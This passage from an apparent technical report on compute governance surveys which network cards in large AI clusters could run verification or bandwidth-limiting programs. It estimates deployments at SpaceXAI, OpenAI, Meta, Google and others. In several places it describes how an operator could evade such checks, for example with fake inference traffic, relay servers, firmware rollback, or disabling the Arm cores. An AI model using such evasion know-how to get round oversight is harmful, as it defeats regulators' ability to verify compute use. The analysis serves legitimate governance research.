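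That protection is weaker for a large cluster, because a thousand servers could each send a different part of the model and, at the same limit, finish in a little over an hour. The cards would need to enforce a shared limit or restrict where data can go. Training servers would also need an exception for checkpoints, preferably one that allowed large transfers only to approved storage. Front-end cards would require less new hardware than the gateways that Cankaya and colleagues propose, but the Verifier would have to trust the operator's equipment.

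DPUs could also control who can use a server. CoreWeave's DPUs already enforce which private network each server belongs to. A regulator could ask the company to keep a secure record of these assignments, or to cut off servers whose user lacked a license. Cutting off a server would stop its user from loading new data or saving results through the blocked connection. A training run already under way might continue, because its data could be in local storage and its gradients would travel over the back-end network.

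A single server without a suitable card could also undermine the control by fetching data over its own front-end connection and passing it to the blocked servers over the back-end. For access control, covering 95% of a cluster's servers may therefore be much less than 95% as effective as covering them all, unless the back-end switches also isolate the blocked servers.

Front-end traffic could also help check a claim that a cluster only serves users. Such a cluster should receive a steady flow of requests, whereas a cluster training a new model should write large checkpoints at intervals. But an operator could send fake requests to make training look like ordinary use. Reinforcement learning is also harder to tell apart from serving users, because the model generates large numbers of answers during training. Traffic patterns would be more useful for choosing which clusters to inspect than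 for proving a violation.

Microsoft could use Azure Boost to enforce any of these rules on its customer OpenAI. When Google trains its own models on servers with Titanium cards, the same checks would amount to Google monitoring itself.

### Front-end cards by operator

The table leaves out Amazon, whose Nitro cards can serve both networks. "Strong" means that the operator itself places the card in its AI servers.

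| Operator | Front-end card | Designer | Evidence for AI servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | BlueField DPU, with BlueField-4 planned | NVIDIA | Strong: the company reports one in every server |
| Smaller GPU clouds | BlueField-3 | NVIDIA | Moderate: Chu and colleagues describe the group as a whole |
| Microsoft, GB300 servers | Azure Boost | Microsoft | Strong for the card; unconfirmed for the 2024 DPU chip |
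| Microsoft, general-purpose servers | Pensando DPU in some services | AMD | None for AI servers |
| Google, GPU servers | Titanium IPU | Google, probably with Intel | Strong for the card; indirect for Intel's chip |
| Google, TPU servers | Titanium controller | Google | Weak: one secondary report |
| Oracle | Probably a Pensando DPU | AMD | Moderate: Oracle uses AMD DPUs, but the link to a specific AI server is missing |
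| Meta | Unknown; possibly FBNIC | Meta, if FBNIC | Unconfirmed, and FBNIC may not count as a DPU |

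## BlueField-3 SuperNICs on the back-end network

Unlike the front-end cards, the BlueField-3 SuperNIC carries gradients between servers, and it has a full processor that could run a governance program. But NVIDIA ships it with that processor turned off. The card therefore adds to coverage only if its owner turns the processor on, and the owner of the largest known deployment has not said publicly whether it has done so.

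### A smaller version of the DPU

NVIDIA's main SuperNIC for a single GPU is the B3140H, which has one 400-gigabit port. It has half the Arm cores and half the memory of a BlueField-3 DPU, and it runs on slot power, while the current DPUs need an extra power cable. Otherwise it is a similar computer. According to NVIDIA, it has a 128-gigabyte drive and its own baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart or reconfigure the card without going through the host.

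NVIDIA describes the BlueField-3 as a "computer-in-front-of-a-computer" and suggests running security programs on its Arm cores to block malicious traffic from a compromised host. A governance program would work similarly, but it would guard against the host's owner rather than an intruder.

The smaller memory limits how much such a program could inspect. The SuperNIC has one 64-bit memory channel that makes 5,200 million transfers per second, so its maximum rate is

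5,200 million × 8 bytes ≈ 42 gigabytes per second.

The network port can deliver 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, so the Arm cores could not copy all of the traffic into the card's memory. The card's 16 gigabytes of memory would also hold only about a third of a second of traffic in one direction. Sampling is much more practical, because one percent of the traffic in both directions would be 1 gigabyte per second, and the guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne propose needs only a small sample.

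The scheme also uses encryption to control which accelerators can work together. NVIDIA sells the B3140H with its encryption circuits either enabled or disabled. A card with them disabled could sample traffic but would be poorly suited to this part of the scheme.

### Who can turn on the Arm cores

BlueField-3 SuperNICs ship in NIC mode, one of three modes that NVIDIA lists for BlueField-3 cards. In this mode the Arm cores are inactive and the card works like an ordinary ConnectX. NVIDIA says NIC mode uses less power and host memory and improves network performance, so a buyer who only wants a fast network has little reason to switch modes.

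In DPU mode, the default for BlueField-3 DPUs, the Arm cores are on and control the card's network functions. When the server starts, the card blocks the host from the network until a virtual switch on the Arm cores has loaded its rules. The virtual switch can examine just the first packet of each new flow and write a rule that lets the packet hardware handle the rest. A governance program could use the same method to refuse connections between certain servers. But it could inspect little of the traffic on an approved connection unless its rules also sent some later packets to the Arm cores.

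Even in DPU mode, an administrator on the host can by default update the card's firmware, or turn the Arm cores off again with one command and a restart. NVIDIA offers a stricter version, called Zero Trust, in which the host can't change the mode and the operator can also stop it from installing firmware or reading the card's hardware counters. Whoever administers the Arm cores and the card's management controller then controls the card.

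A SuperNIC can run in any of these modes. To put one in Zero Trust mode, the operator would switch it to DPU mode, from the host or through the management controller, and restart it. The operator would then set up the networking software on the Arm cores and run a command there to lock out the host. Someone who controls the Arm cores can reverse these steps, so Zero Trust protects the card from the host but not from the operator.

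The four tests give a different result for each mode:

| Test | NIC mode, as shipped | DPU mode | Zero Trust mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an offload card | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| On the back-end | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Independent of the host | Fail: the Arm cores run no software | Fail by default: the host can turn off the Arm cores | Pass |
| Reprogrammable | Not reached | Not reached | Pass, at least for connection rules and sampling |

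The card passes the first test with its Arm cores off because that test requires only that the processor exist. Passing the last test in Zero Trust mode means the operator can load an ordinary Linux program, but NVIDIA's documentation of the modes gives no figure for the performance lost outside NIC mode.

### Colossus

The main known user of BlueField-3 SuperNICs on the back-end network is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. In October 2024, NVIDIA (2024) announced that xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, had 100,000 Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell. Their back-end network combined the SuperNICs with SN5600 switches from Spectrum-X, NVIDIA's line of Ethernet equipment for AI. xAI was using the cluster to train its Grok models and was doubling it to 200,000 GPUs.

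NVIDIA reported that this network sustained 95% of its possible throughput, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet at that scale. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they help explain why xAI would choose the card. The packet hardware and small programmable cores can do the card's share of the congestion control and packet reordering behind this gain, so xAI could benefit without using the Arm cores.

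The number of cards comes from *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024), an account of a site visit. Each GPU has its own SuperNIC, and each server has eight GPUs. The first phase therefore had about 12,500 servers and 100,000 SuperNICs, and the SuperNICs had 800,000 Arm cores in total. Supermicro, which made the servers, sponsored the article, and Kennedy was deliberately vague about some details. The count is still credible because Supermicro also specifies eight BlueField-3 SuperNICs for the back-end network in its Spectrum-X design for eight-GPU servers.

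Each server in Colossus also has a ninth 400-gigabit link, which connects its main processors to a separate set of switches. Kennedy does not name the card on this link. Supermicro's design uses a BlueField-3 DPU with two 200-gigabit ports for storage and management. Colossus may have a DPU there too, although a single 400-gigabit link does not quite match the two ports in Supermicro's design.

Neither NVIDIA nor Kennedy says which mode the SuperNICs use. NIC mode is the most likely because it is the factory setting and the faster mode, and because xAI was training its own models on its own cluster, so it had less need than a cloud company to protect the network from the host. If so, none of the suitable processors on Colossus's back-end network were running, though it had one of the largest collections of them on any such network.

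Turning them on would not require new hardware, but it would be a large change to a working cluster. xAI would have 100,000 more Linux computers to update and monitor. Each would also be a new point of failure. If a card failed to load its network rules, its GPU would lose its connection to the other servers and could hold up the whole training run. An operator would probably want a strong reason to accept that risk, such as a legal requirement or a customer's demand.

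### The Blackwell phases and Colossus 2

The newer parts of SpaceXAI's clusters are much larger than the original one, and less information about their network cards is public. Colossus 1, the company's current name for the first site, grew to 230,000 GPUs with the addition of 30,000 GB200s, according to the Chinese news report *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (凤凰网, 2026). Musk's September 2026 count for Colossus 2, given in the same report, was 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, with another 660,000 GB300s planned by the end of the year. These figures add up to 1.44 million GPUs. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) gives the same total.

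| GPUs | Number | Back-end card |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, first phase of Colossus 1 | 100,000 | BlueField-3 SuperNIC, confirmed by NVIDIA |
| Hopper, second phase of Colossus 1 | 100,000 | Probably the same |
| GB200, both sites | 140,000 | Unknown |
| GB300, running in September 2026 | 440,000 | Very probably ConnectX-8 |
| GB300, planned by the end of 2026 | 660,000 | Very probably ConnectX-8 |

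The second Hopper phase extended an existing cluster, and a different card would have complicated a network that already worked. The GB200s are harder to judge because NVIDIA's reference design uses the ConnectX-7, but xAI may have preferred the BlueField-3 SuperNIC, which it already used with Spectrum-X. For the GB300s, the ConnectX-8 is part of NVIDIA's standard tray, and there is no sign that SpaceXAI replaced it. If the company also kept the tray's BlueField-3 DPU, those servers have a full processor only on the front-end network.

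In September 2026, 13% of SpaceXAI's 780,000 GPUs had a confirmed BlueField-3 SuperNIC. The share rises to 26% if the GPUs in the second Hopper phase also have one, and to 44% if every GB200 does too. If all the planned GB300s arrive, these shares would fall to 7%, 14% and 24%. The shares of computing power would be lower still, because a Blackwell GPU has more than twice the peak 8-bit speed of a Hopper GPU.

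Later construction will probably reduce them further. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reported at the start of November 2026 that Musk had announced two more Colossus 2 sites in Southaven, Mississippi. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, count 3.6 gigawatts of SpaceX data centers under construction and report that the company expects about 13 gigawatts in 2027. SpaceXAI is also among the first adopters of the Spectrum-6, NVIDIA's next Ethernet switch. NVIDIA pairs it with the ConnectX-9, another card without Arm cores.

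SpaceX has since become a cloud company, which gives it a reason xAI lacked in 2024 to isolate tenants. In June 2026 it agreed to rent GB300s in Colossus to Reflection AI, a developer of open-source models, for $150 million a month, according to Clubic's *SpaceX : l'IA « Colossus » au cœur d'un data center géant* (2026). A regulator could ask SpaceX to enforce rules on this customer, much as it could ask CoreWeave. The back-end cards installed with the older GPUs have a processor that could run SpaceX's own control software, but Reflection AI is renting the newer GPUs, whose back-end cards have no such processor if SpaceX follows NVIDIA's standard design.

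### Other users

It is hard to name a second deployment of this size. Supermicro's design covers servers with H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, so its customers could have bought the same arrangement of eight SuperNICs and one DPU. Smaller clusters of this kind therefore probably exist, but the design's availability doesn't show how many.

The Spectrum-X brand once implied a BlueField-3 SuperNIC, but it now also covers ConnectX cards, so an announcement that a cluster uses Spectrum-X doesn't show which card it has. NVIDIA lists CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius, Oracle, SpaceXAI and Tesla as early adopters of Spectrum-6, but being on that list isn't evidence that a company uses BlueField-3. An estimate that assumed every Spectrum-X cluster had a full processor on its back-end network would be far too high.

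### How the ConnectX-8 took over

For about two years after its launch in November 2023, the BlueField-3 SuperNIC was NVIDIA's leading card for Ethernet traffic between GPUs. But its chip contains a ConnectX-7 network section, which limits it to 400 gigabits per second. For the GB300, NVIDIA wanted 800 gigabits per second per GPU, which the ConnectX-8 could provide.

The newer ConnectX-8 handles the tasks that made the BlueField-3 useful in Spectrum-X. NVIDIA lists packet reordering, congestion control and built-in encryption among the features of its SuperNICs. The ConnectX-8 has no Arm processor, but most buyers would hardly notice, since NVIDIA had been shipping the BlueField-3 SuperNIC with that processor turned off. They also no longer have to pay for it or find room for it. For a governance scheme the loss is serious, because an operator can turn on a BlueField-3's Arm cores by changing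 its mode but cannot add Arm cores to a ConnectX-8.

NVIDIA's hardware manual still lists the B3140H as in mass production, so new clusters could use it, particularly with older types of server. Their network would run at half the speed of one built with the ConnectX-8. The largest clusters, which now consist mostly of GB300s and their successors, seem unlikely to use it.

In October 2024, every GPU in SpaceXAI's Colossus had a full processor on its back-end card, but probably none of the GB300s the company has added since then has one. The industry-wide trend is less certain because many Hopper clusters didn't have BlueField-3 SuperNICs to begin with. Still, if Colossus accounted for much of the back-end compute with a DPU-class chip in 2024, the share of new compute with such a chip has probably fallen. BlueField Astra, in which a DPU controls the back-end cards, could partly reverse this.

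## Back-end networks built on ConnectX, Broadcom and AMD network cards

OpenAI's largest training clusters and several other large NVIDIA clusters use the ConnectX-8 on their back-end networks, while others use the older ConnectX-7. Neither card has a general-purpose processor, so a scheme that needs a separate computer on the back-end card can't reach these clusters. A scheme that needs only the small programmable cores on the ConnectX-8 might reach many of them.

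### OpenAI's clusters at Microsoft and Oracle

The best evidence is *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the engineers who built OpenAI's training network. It describes two large clusters that combine GB200 racks with ConnectX-8 cards, one per GPU. One training job ran on 50,000 GPUs and another on 75,000, so about 75,000 of these cards carried gradients in the larger job. NVIDIA's reference design pairs the GB200 with the ConnectX-7, so inferring the card from the GPU model would have given the wrong answer.

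Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) is a network protocol that OpenAI developed with Microsoft and several chip companies. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), MRC runs on all of OpenAI's largest GB200 supercomputers, including the Stargate site that Oracle built in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers.

Sources conflict on which network cards Abilene uses. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Oracle's Zettascale10 clusters use BlueField-3 SuperNICs, and Oracle (2025) calls Zettascale10 the fabric behind the Abilene supercluster. If both were right, Abilene would have a full processor on every back-end card, as the first phase of Colossus does. But OpenAI describes MRC as built into 800-gigabit cards, and the BlueField-3 supports at most 400 gigabits. Araujo and colleagues implemented MRC on the ConnectX-8, two AMD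 cards and Broadcom's Thor Ultra, but not on any BlueField. SiliconANGLE may have relied on a general description of Spectrum-X, which originally came with the BlueField-3 SuperNIC.

MRC gives the network card more control than it has in an ordinary cluster. The card spreads the packets of each transfer over a hundred or more paths, which run through four or eight separate networks called planes. It writes the full route into each packet's address, and the switches follow it without computing routes themselves. If a packet is lost, the card stops using that path within tens of microseconds. A tap on one link would therefore catch only a scattered part of any transfer, whereas the sending card handles all of it. This makes the card a better place for checks than a link, but it also means that whoever configures the card controls the routes.

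At Abilene, the cloud company might not be the one that writes the network cards' software. Oracle's *Introduction* to its multiplane network explains that Oracle normally supplies the cards' software and firmware but lets key customers write their own. Oracle does not name these customers, though OpenAI is an obvious candidate because it helped to design MRC. A regulator would have trouble relying on the cloud company to enforce rules on a tenant that had written the card's software. NVIDIA would probably still be involved, because a ConnectX-8 accepts only firmware with an approved signature.

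Microsoft also uses the ConnectX-8 with InfiniBand. Its first large GB300 cluster for OpenAI has 4,608 GPUs, and NVIDIA says ConnectX-8 cards and InfiniBand switches give each GPU 800 gigabits per second. Microsoft called this cluster the first of many and planned to expand to hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The cluster uses the same card as the MRC clusters, but a governance program written for Ethernet might not work over InfiniBand.

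Another Microsoft card could eventually change this. Khalilov, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *PCM*, tested a pair of Microsoft's own "1P" DPUs, each with two 200-gigabit ports. The 1P runs Microsoft's own version of RDMA in hardware, alongside cores with 192 hardware threads (instruction streams the cores can switch between). The 1P can therefore do the basic job of a back-end card, but there is no evidence that it carries gradients in a large AI cluster, and it is half as fast as the ConnectX-8.

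### Meta, CoreWeave and Google

Meta changed NVIDIA's GB200 design but kept NVIDIA's network cards for the back-end. Its version, Catalina, holds 72 GPUs across two racks. Arnold and Bowman (2025), in *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)*, show two ConnectX-7 cards for each GPU, with a separate card for the front-end. Each GPU therefore has 800 gigabits per second of back-end capacity, the same as in OpenAI's clusters, but from 400-gigabit cards. A full Catalina system has 144 back-end cards, none of which has a general-purpose processor.

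Less is known about the network cards in Meta's newer clusters. Meta designed its Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric to work with cards from several vendors and with its own accelerators. It designed its Non-Scheduled Fabric for its largest clusters, such as Prometheus. Meta's *OCP Summit 2025 The Open Future of Networking Hardware for AI* (2025) covers the switches for both networks in detail but does not name a network card.

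Converge Digest reports that Meta is adopting GB300 systems and Spectrum-X Ethernet. Meta's GB300s probably use ConnectX-8 cards, as NVIDIA's standard GB300 tray does, but this is unconfirmed, and Meta has redesigned a tray before. The reported adoption of Spectrum-X is weak evidence about the cards, because Meta also builds its own switch around NVIDIA's Spectrum-4 chip. The card in Prometheus is unknown.

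CoreWeave, whose BlueField DPUs serve the front-end network, probably uses ConnectX-7 or ConnectX-8 cards on the back-end, though this is inferred from the hardware it buys rather than from a statement by CoreWeave. NVIDIA's standard trays use these cards for the back-end, and NVIDIA also builds the ConnectX-8 into the HGX B300, a board with eight GPUs for more conventional servers. Replacing the cards would mean redesigning part of the server.

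Google's documentation leaves less doubt: its Titanium ML network adapter builds on the ConnectX-7, and its A4X Max servers use the ConnectX-8.

*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's customers have deployed Spectrum-X in tens of clusters with over a million GPUs in total. It describes the design as a combination of Spectrum switches and ConnectX cards. The total is only a rough guide to how many GPUs are networked through ConnectX cards, because it may include GPUs with BlueField-3 SuperNICs, such as the Hoppers in Colossus, and it leaves out InfiniBand clusters, such as Microsoft's GB300 cluster.

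### NVIDIA clusters in China

The back-end cards of Chinese companies are harder to identify. Alibaba has published the design of its HPN training network, which Araujo and colleagues describe as connecting up to 15,000 GPUs through two layers of switches. Each server connects to two edge switches, so it stays online if one fails. But this layout could work with either a ConnectX-7 or a BlueField-3 SuperNIC, and Supermicro's eight-GPU server designs show that a buyer of Hopper GPUs could get the BlueField-3.

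There is more evidence for an offload card on Alibaba's front-end. *SCENIC* (Ramhorst, Heer et al., 2026), a paper about programmable network cards, lists Alibaba's CIPU with Amazon's Nitro as a large-scale deployment for network virtualization, storage and security. Alibaba's AI servers probably have a CIPU too, for the same reasons that Google's have a Titanium card, but deployment across the cloud as a whole doesn't prove that the AI servers have one.

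The cards that ByteDance and Tencent use on both networks should count as unknown. Assuming the two companies copied NVIDIA's reference design would be risky, since Microsoft, Google and Meta all departed from it in some way.

### What a ConnectX card contains

The ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 can both encrypt packets as they pass through. Burstein (2025), in *ConnectX-8 SuperNIC*, says that the newer card can do this at its full 800 gigabits per second. That is fast enough for the encryption in Petrie and Aarne's scheme. However, the card has no separate computer to hold the keys. The host's software normally supplies them, so the operator controls who can decrypt the traffic.

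The firmware is better protected because the card's signature check relies on a hardware root of trust, a part of the chip that software cannot change. In principle, a root of trust can also let a card sign a statement of which firmware it is running, which an outsider could verify remotely. This could show that a card had NVIDIA's official firmware, including any governance function NVIDIA had added, but not what the host had asked the firmware to do.

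The ConnectX-8 also contains a switch for PCIe, the standard connection between the parts of a server. In a GB300 tray, this switch connects the GPU to the network, the host's Grace processor and a local drive. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA ConnectX-8 SuperNIC PCIe Gen6 800G NIC Detailed* (2025) lists 16 lanes to the GPU, 16 slower lanes to the Grace processor and four to the drive.

The chip is therefore close to more of the GPU's data than an ordinary network card is. Repeated reads of a cached dataset, which can bypass the front-end DPU, would pass through the chip. But it is not a full interlock, because the GPU also has a direct link to the Grace processor and NVLink connections to other GPUs. It is also unclear whether any program on the card could inspect data in the PCIe switch. Burstein presents the programmable cores as a place to run algorithms that keep the network efficient, and the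 cores receive their events from the network hardware.

For a governance scheme, the main difference between the ConnectX-7 and the ConnectX-8 is the ConnectX-8's programmable cores. It has 16 of them, each with 16 hardware threads, and they use RISC-V, an open instruction set. On a ConnectX-7, a governance function would have to go into NVIDIA's firmware or use the fixed packet rules.

### What outsiders can program on a ConnectX-8

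NVIDIA lets customers replace the card's congestion control, the logic that decides how fast the card sends data on each connection. Customers compile their own version with NVIDIA's compiler and load it onto the card's small cores through the DOCA PCC interface.

Khalilov and colleagues at ETH Zürich, Broadcom, Microsoft and a Spanish university used this interface to run Swift, an algorithm that slows a sender down when its packets take longer to make the round trip. They tested it with three ConnectX-8 cards sending to a fourth over a 100-gigabit connection. As the senders started and stopped at different times, the active ones continued to share the connection almost equally. In a separate speed test, the program could react about once every three packets at 800 gigabits per second, using only a fifth of the card's threads.

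So a company other than NVIDIA can write a program that controls live traffic on a ConnectX-8, but the program can change only the sending rate. It receives acknowledgments, reports of lost packets and timing measurements, but not the data itself. Khalilov and colleagues could not use it to choose packets' paths, and the software that connects their program to the packet hardware is closed source. The same card does choose paths when it runs MRC, so the restriction comes at least partly from what NVIDIA lets customers program, and NVIDIA could relax it.

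Even this narrow interface might support a governance rule that limits traffic between groups of servers. Khalilov and colleagues estimate how much data a connection has carried by multiplying the number of acknowledgments by the packet size. A similar program could meter the traffic between groups and slow it once it exceeded the limit. This would resemble the bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart discuss. It would cost much less than rewiring a data center, but it would be easier to undo. DOCA PCC also requires RoCE, the Ethernet version of RDMA, so the program would not run as written on Microsoft's InfiniBand cluster. It is also unclear whether the program could run alongside MRC, which has its own way of handling congestion.

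DOCA PCC is not the only way to use the small cores. They can also run programs that receive and hash packets, which is closer to what an interlock needs. The difficulty is speed. At 800 gigabits per second, a packet with 4,096 bytes arrives every 41 nanoseconds. Khalilov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a core that runs at 1.5 gigahertz and completes one instruction every two cycles. For each packet, that core has time for

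(41 × 10⁻⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁹) × 0.5 ≈ 31 instructions.

Sixteen such cores would have time for about 490 instructions per packet. Reading the packet eight bytes at a time takes 512, so the cores together could not read every packet even once, let alone analyze it. Khashab and colleagues at NVIDIA similarly argue that load balancing in their own product has to be done in hardware because software cannot react in time at these speeds.

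Sampling packets is more realistic. If the cores received one packet in a hundred, they would have about 49,000 instructions for each one they received. That should be enough to compute a hash, especially with the card's hashing circuits. The packet hardware would first have to copy some RDMA packets to the cores, and it is uncertain whether customers can make it do so.

The cores are poorly suited to the other check that Petrie and Aarne propose, which is recomputing part of a GPU's calculation. GPUs train models using floating-point arithmetic, which the cores have no hardware for. When Khalilov and colleagues needed square roots for Swift, their first version computed only about 105,000 per second on each thread. A better algorithm raised that to 532,000, which is still negligible compared with a GPU's throughput.

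### Closed firmware

Large customers can get much deeper changes if the vendors help. OpenAI worked with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA for two years on the MRC protocol, which changed how network cards in the largest clusters send every packet. NVIDIA says its ConnectX cards can run other custom protocols. MRC is a good technical precedent for a governance function in firmware, but a weaker precedent for the incentives, because it made training more reliable and everyone involved wanted it to work.

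Ramhorst and colleagues doubt that customers can do much without such help. They argue that closed firmware and fixed hardware make it hard to change how commercial cards move data, so researchers often have to test new network protocols in simulation. Existing software kits, such as NVIDIA's DOCA and AMD's equivalent, tie a program to one vendor, so a governance scheme would need a separate version for each.

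Ramhorst and colleagues' comparison covers DPUs such as the BlueField-3, AMD's Elba and Intel's E2000, but not the ConnectX-8. They point out that a DPU's Arm cores sit off the main data path and are slow to access memory, while the small cores on the path are individually slow. This makes the comparison more worrying for DPU-based schemes, because even a card with a full processor may be unable to process data at the speed of the network.

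Ramhorst and colleagues instead built SCENIC, an open-design card that passes network traffic through reconfigurable circuits on an FPGA. At 200 gigabits per second, a packet arrives about every 167 nanoseconds, so the circuits have roughly 65 clock cycles to process it. Ramhorst and colleagues have an interest in stressing the faults of commercial cards, but Khalilov and colleagues ran into similar restrictions on the ConnectX-8. An open design would also suit governance because both sides could inspect it. However, SCENIC is only a research prototype and runs at a quarter of the speed of the ConnectX-8.

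### AMD's Pollara and Vulcano

AMD sells the Pensando Pollara 400, a 400-gigabit card, for both back-end and front-end networks. Its packet hardware is more open to programming than NVIDIA's appears to be. Programmers write code in P4, a language for specifying how a device should handle packets, and the card runs that code on packets as they pass.

Araujo and colleagues used this feature in a test cluster with 64 AMD GPUs. They loaded every card with a P4 program that randomly dropped 0.1% or 1% of incoming packets, to compare how well MRC and standard RoCE recovered. The test shows that the hardware can apply a new rule to live traffic, and a governance scheme could use the same mechanism to drop packets from servers outside an approved group. But AMD engineers took part in the experiment, and P4 programs for AMD's cards depend on AMD's own compiler, so the test doesn't show that a regulator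 could install such a rule without AMD.

AMD's Elba DPU has Arm cores, but AMD describes the Pollara as a NIC with programmable packet engines. In an estimate, the Pollara should count as failing the first test unless AMD confirms that customers can run their own operating system on it.

Oracle is the main known user of AMD's Pollara card. Converge Digest's *Oracle Taps AMD MI355X GPUs for Zettascale AI Supercluster* reported that Oracle would put Pollara cards on the back-end of a supercluster with up to 131,072 MI355X GPUs. That number is the design maximum, not a count of installed GPUs. Oracle has since made its MI355X servers generally available, each with eight GPUs and 3,200 gigabits per second of back-end capacity, which is what eight Pollara cards would provide. The cards are therefore probably in service, but nobody has published how many. AMD (2025) also announced servers from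 other manufacturers with the card already installed.

The Pollara's 800-gigabit successor is called Vulcano. TechRadar's *AMD debuts a 400GbE AI network card* reported that AMD planned to launch it in 2026. According to a statement in TechFinitive's interview about Oracle's network, the card is already deployed. Araujo and colleagues implemented MRC on Vulcano.

Vulcano's first large deployment could be with Oracle's order of newer AMD GPUs. AMD announced that Oracle would install 50,000 MI450s starting in the third quarter of 2026 and add more in 2027. They will use AMD's Helios rack with its next generation of Pensando networking. The order is large enough to affect coverage, but the announcement doesn't show how many of these GPUs are running.

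### Broadcom's Thor

OpenAI says that it trained models on hardware from NVIDIA and Broadcom, but in the large production clusters that Araujo and colleagues describe, the Broadcom parts are switch chips and the network cards are NVIDIA's.

Broadcom makes back-end cards. Its 400-gigabit Thor was on the market by August 2025, according to ServeTheHome. *Meta Advances Open Network Fabrics for AI Clusters at OCP Summit 2025*, published by Converge Digest, mentions the introduction of the 800-gigabit Thor Ultra. The only named Thor Ultra installation in these accounts is a test cluster of 16 servers with one workstation GPU each, where Araujo and colleagues ran the cards at half speed.

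Khalilov and colleagues describe the Thor cards as programmable in a C-like language tied to Broadcom's own packet pipeline. Broadcom publishes the language's specification but not an open-source implementation. Like the Pollara, the cards could apply rules to packets, but they aren't separate computers. Meta's networks accept cards from several vendors, so some of its clusters may use Thor cards, but no large deployment is confirmed.

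| Cluster | Back-end card | Status and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GB200s at Abilene and Fairwater | ConnectX-8 | In service; strong, from OpenAI and the network's engineers |
| Microsoft's 4,608 GB300s for OpenAI | ConnectX-8 | In service; strong, from NVIDIA |
| Meta, Catalina GB200s | ConnectX-7, two per GPU | In service; strong, from Meta's engineers |
| Meta, Prometheus | Unknown | No card named |
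| CoreWeave, GB200s and GB300s | Probably ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8 | In service; inferred from NVIDIA's standard trays |
| Google, A4X and A4X Max | ConnectX-7 technology and ConnectX-8 | In service; strong, from Google |
| Oracle, MI355X servers | Probably Pollara 400 | In service; the announced card matches the speed |
| Oracle, 50,000 MI450s | Probably Vulcano | Announced; number in service unknown |
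| Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent | Unknown | Network designs don't settle the card |

### Whether programmable cores are enough

None of the cards in this table counts as an offload card under the first test, which requires a general-purpose processor. By that standard, back-end coverage of OpenAI's GB200 clusters and Meta's Catalina racks is zero. Accepting the ConnectX-8's small cores as sufficient would bring OpenAI's clusters and most GB300s within reach.

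The small cores on these network cards could limit bandwidth and perhaps sample packets. They could not recompute a GPU's work, and the full interlock logs would be hard to fit on a card with no operating system and little storage. A scheme based on simple limits could therefore reach many more clusters than one based on detailed verification.

Whether a scheme could rely on these cards also depends on whom it has to guard against. Anyone who controls the host can remove a program from a ConnectX-8's small cores, including a developer that runs its own cluster or a customer who rents a whole machine. If the customer rents virtual machines, the cloud company's software stays on the host and could load a program that the customer can't remove.

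A function built into NVIDIA's signed firmware would not have to be loaded from the host, and it might also work on the ConnectX-7. But NVIDIA would have to write and maintain it, and someone would have to stop the operator from reinstalling an older version of the firmware.

| What the scheme requires | NVIDIA back-end cards within reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A function in the card's firmware | ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 SuperNIC | NVIDIA must build it, and operators must install it |
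| A program on the small cores | ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 SuperNIC | On a ConnectX-8, the host can remove it |
| Independent software with its own operating system | BlueField-3 SuperNIC | Few clusters have the card, and it ships with the Arm cores off |

Most NVIDIA clusters can therefore reasonably be called reachable under the schemes in the first two rows, but those schemes give up the main advantage of a DPU, which is that the host does not control it. The scheme in the third row keeps that advantage but cannot reach most of the clusters. A DPU that controlled the ConnectX cards from outside the host could narrow this gap, and NVIDIA is attempting to build one with its Astra design for the ConnectX-9.

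## Cards that control both networks: Amazon's Nitro and BlueField-4 with Astra

Two designs let a cloud company control both the front-end and the back-end network from outside the host. Amazon installs Nitro cards in its servers to carry the traffic on both networks. In NVIDIA's BlueField Astra, ConnectX-9 cards carry the gradients, and a BlueField-4 DPU sets the rules that those cards apply. Amazon's design already runs on some of the world's largest AI clusters, but no operator has publicly confirmed using Astra.

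### How Nitro keeps customers away from the network controls

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out servers through a service called EC2. Each server has one or more Nitro cards and a main board, which holds the processors that run the customer's software. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes the cards as self-contained computers, physically separate from the main board, that provide all the server's network and storage connections. Amazon designs the cards' chips and writes their firmware.

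One of the cards, the Nitro Controller, manages the rest of the server. It accepts commands only from Amazon's control software, checks that the sender has permission for each command, and logs the command. If a server has several Nitro cards, they communicate over a private network that does not depend on the main board.

When the server starts, the Nitro Controller checks its own firmware first, and Amazon's system takes the server out of service if that firmware has changed. A separate Nitro Security Chip on the main board keeps the customer's processors switched off until the Controller has verified the other firmware in the server.

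Most customers rent virtual machines, but some rent the whole machine as bare metal and control everything that runs on the host. The Security Chip still stops the host's processors from rewriting any firmware, and the Nitro cards still handle all access to the network. This is better protection than a BlueField-3 has in its default DPU mode.

AWS has also proved mathematically that the Controller's code for reading incoming commands has no memory-safety errors, a common kind of bug that attackers use to take over a device. A developer trying to escape a governance check would look for such bugs. But the proof covers only that part of the code, and it doesn't protect against someone with physical access to the card.

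### How a gradient crosses a Nitro card

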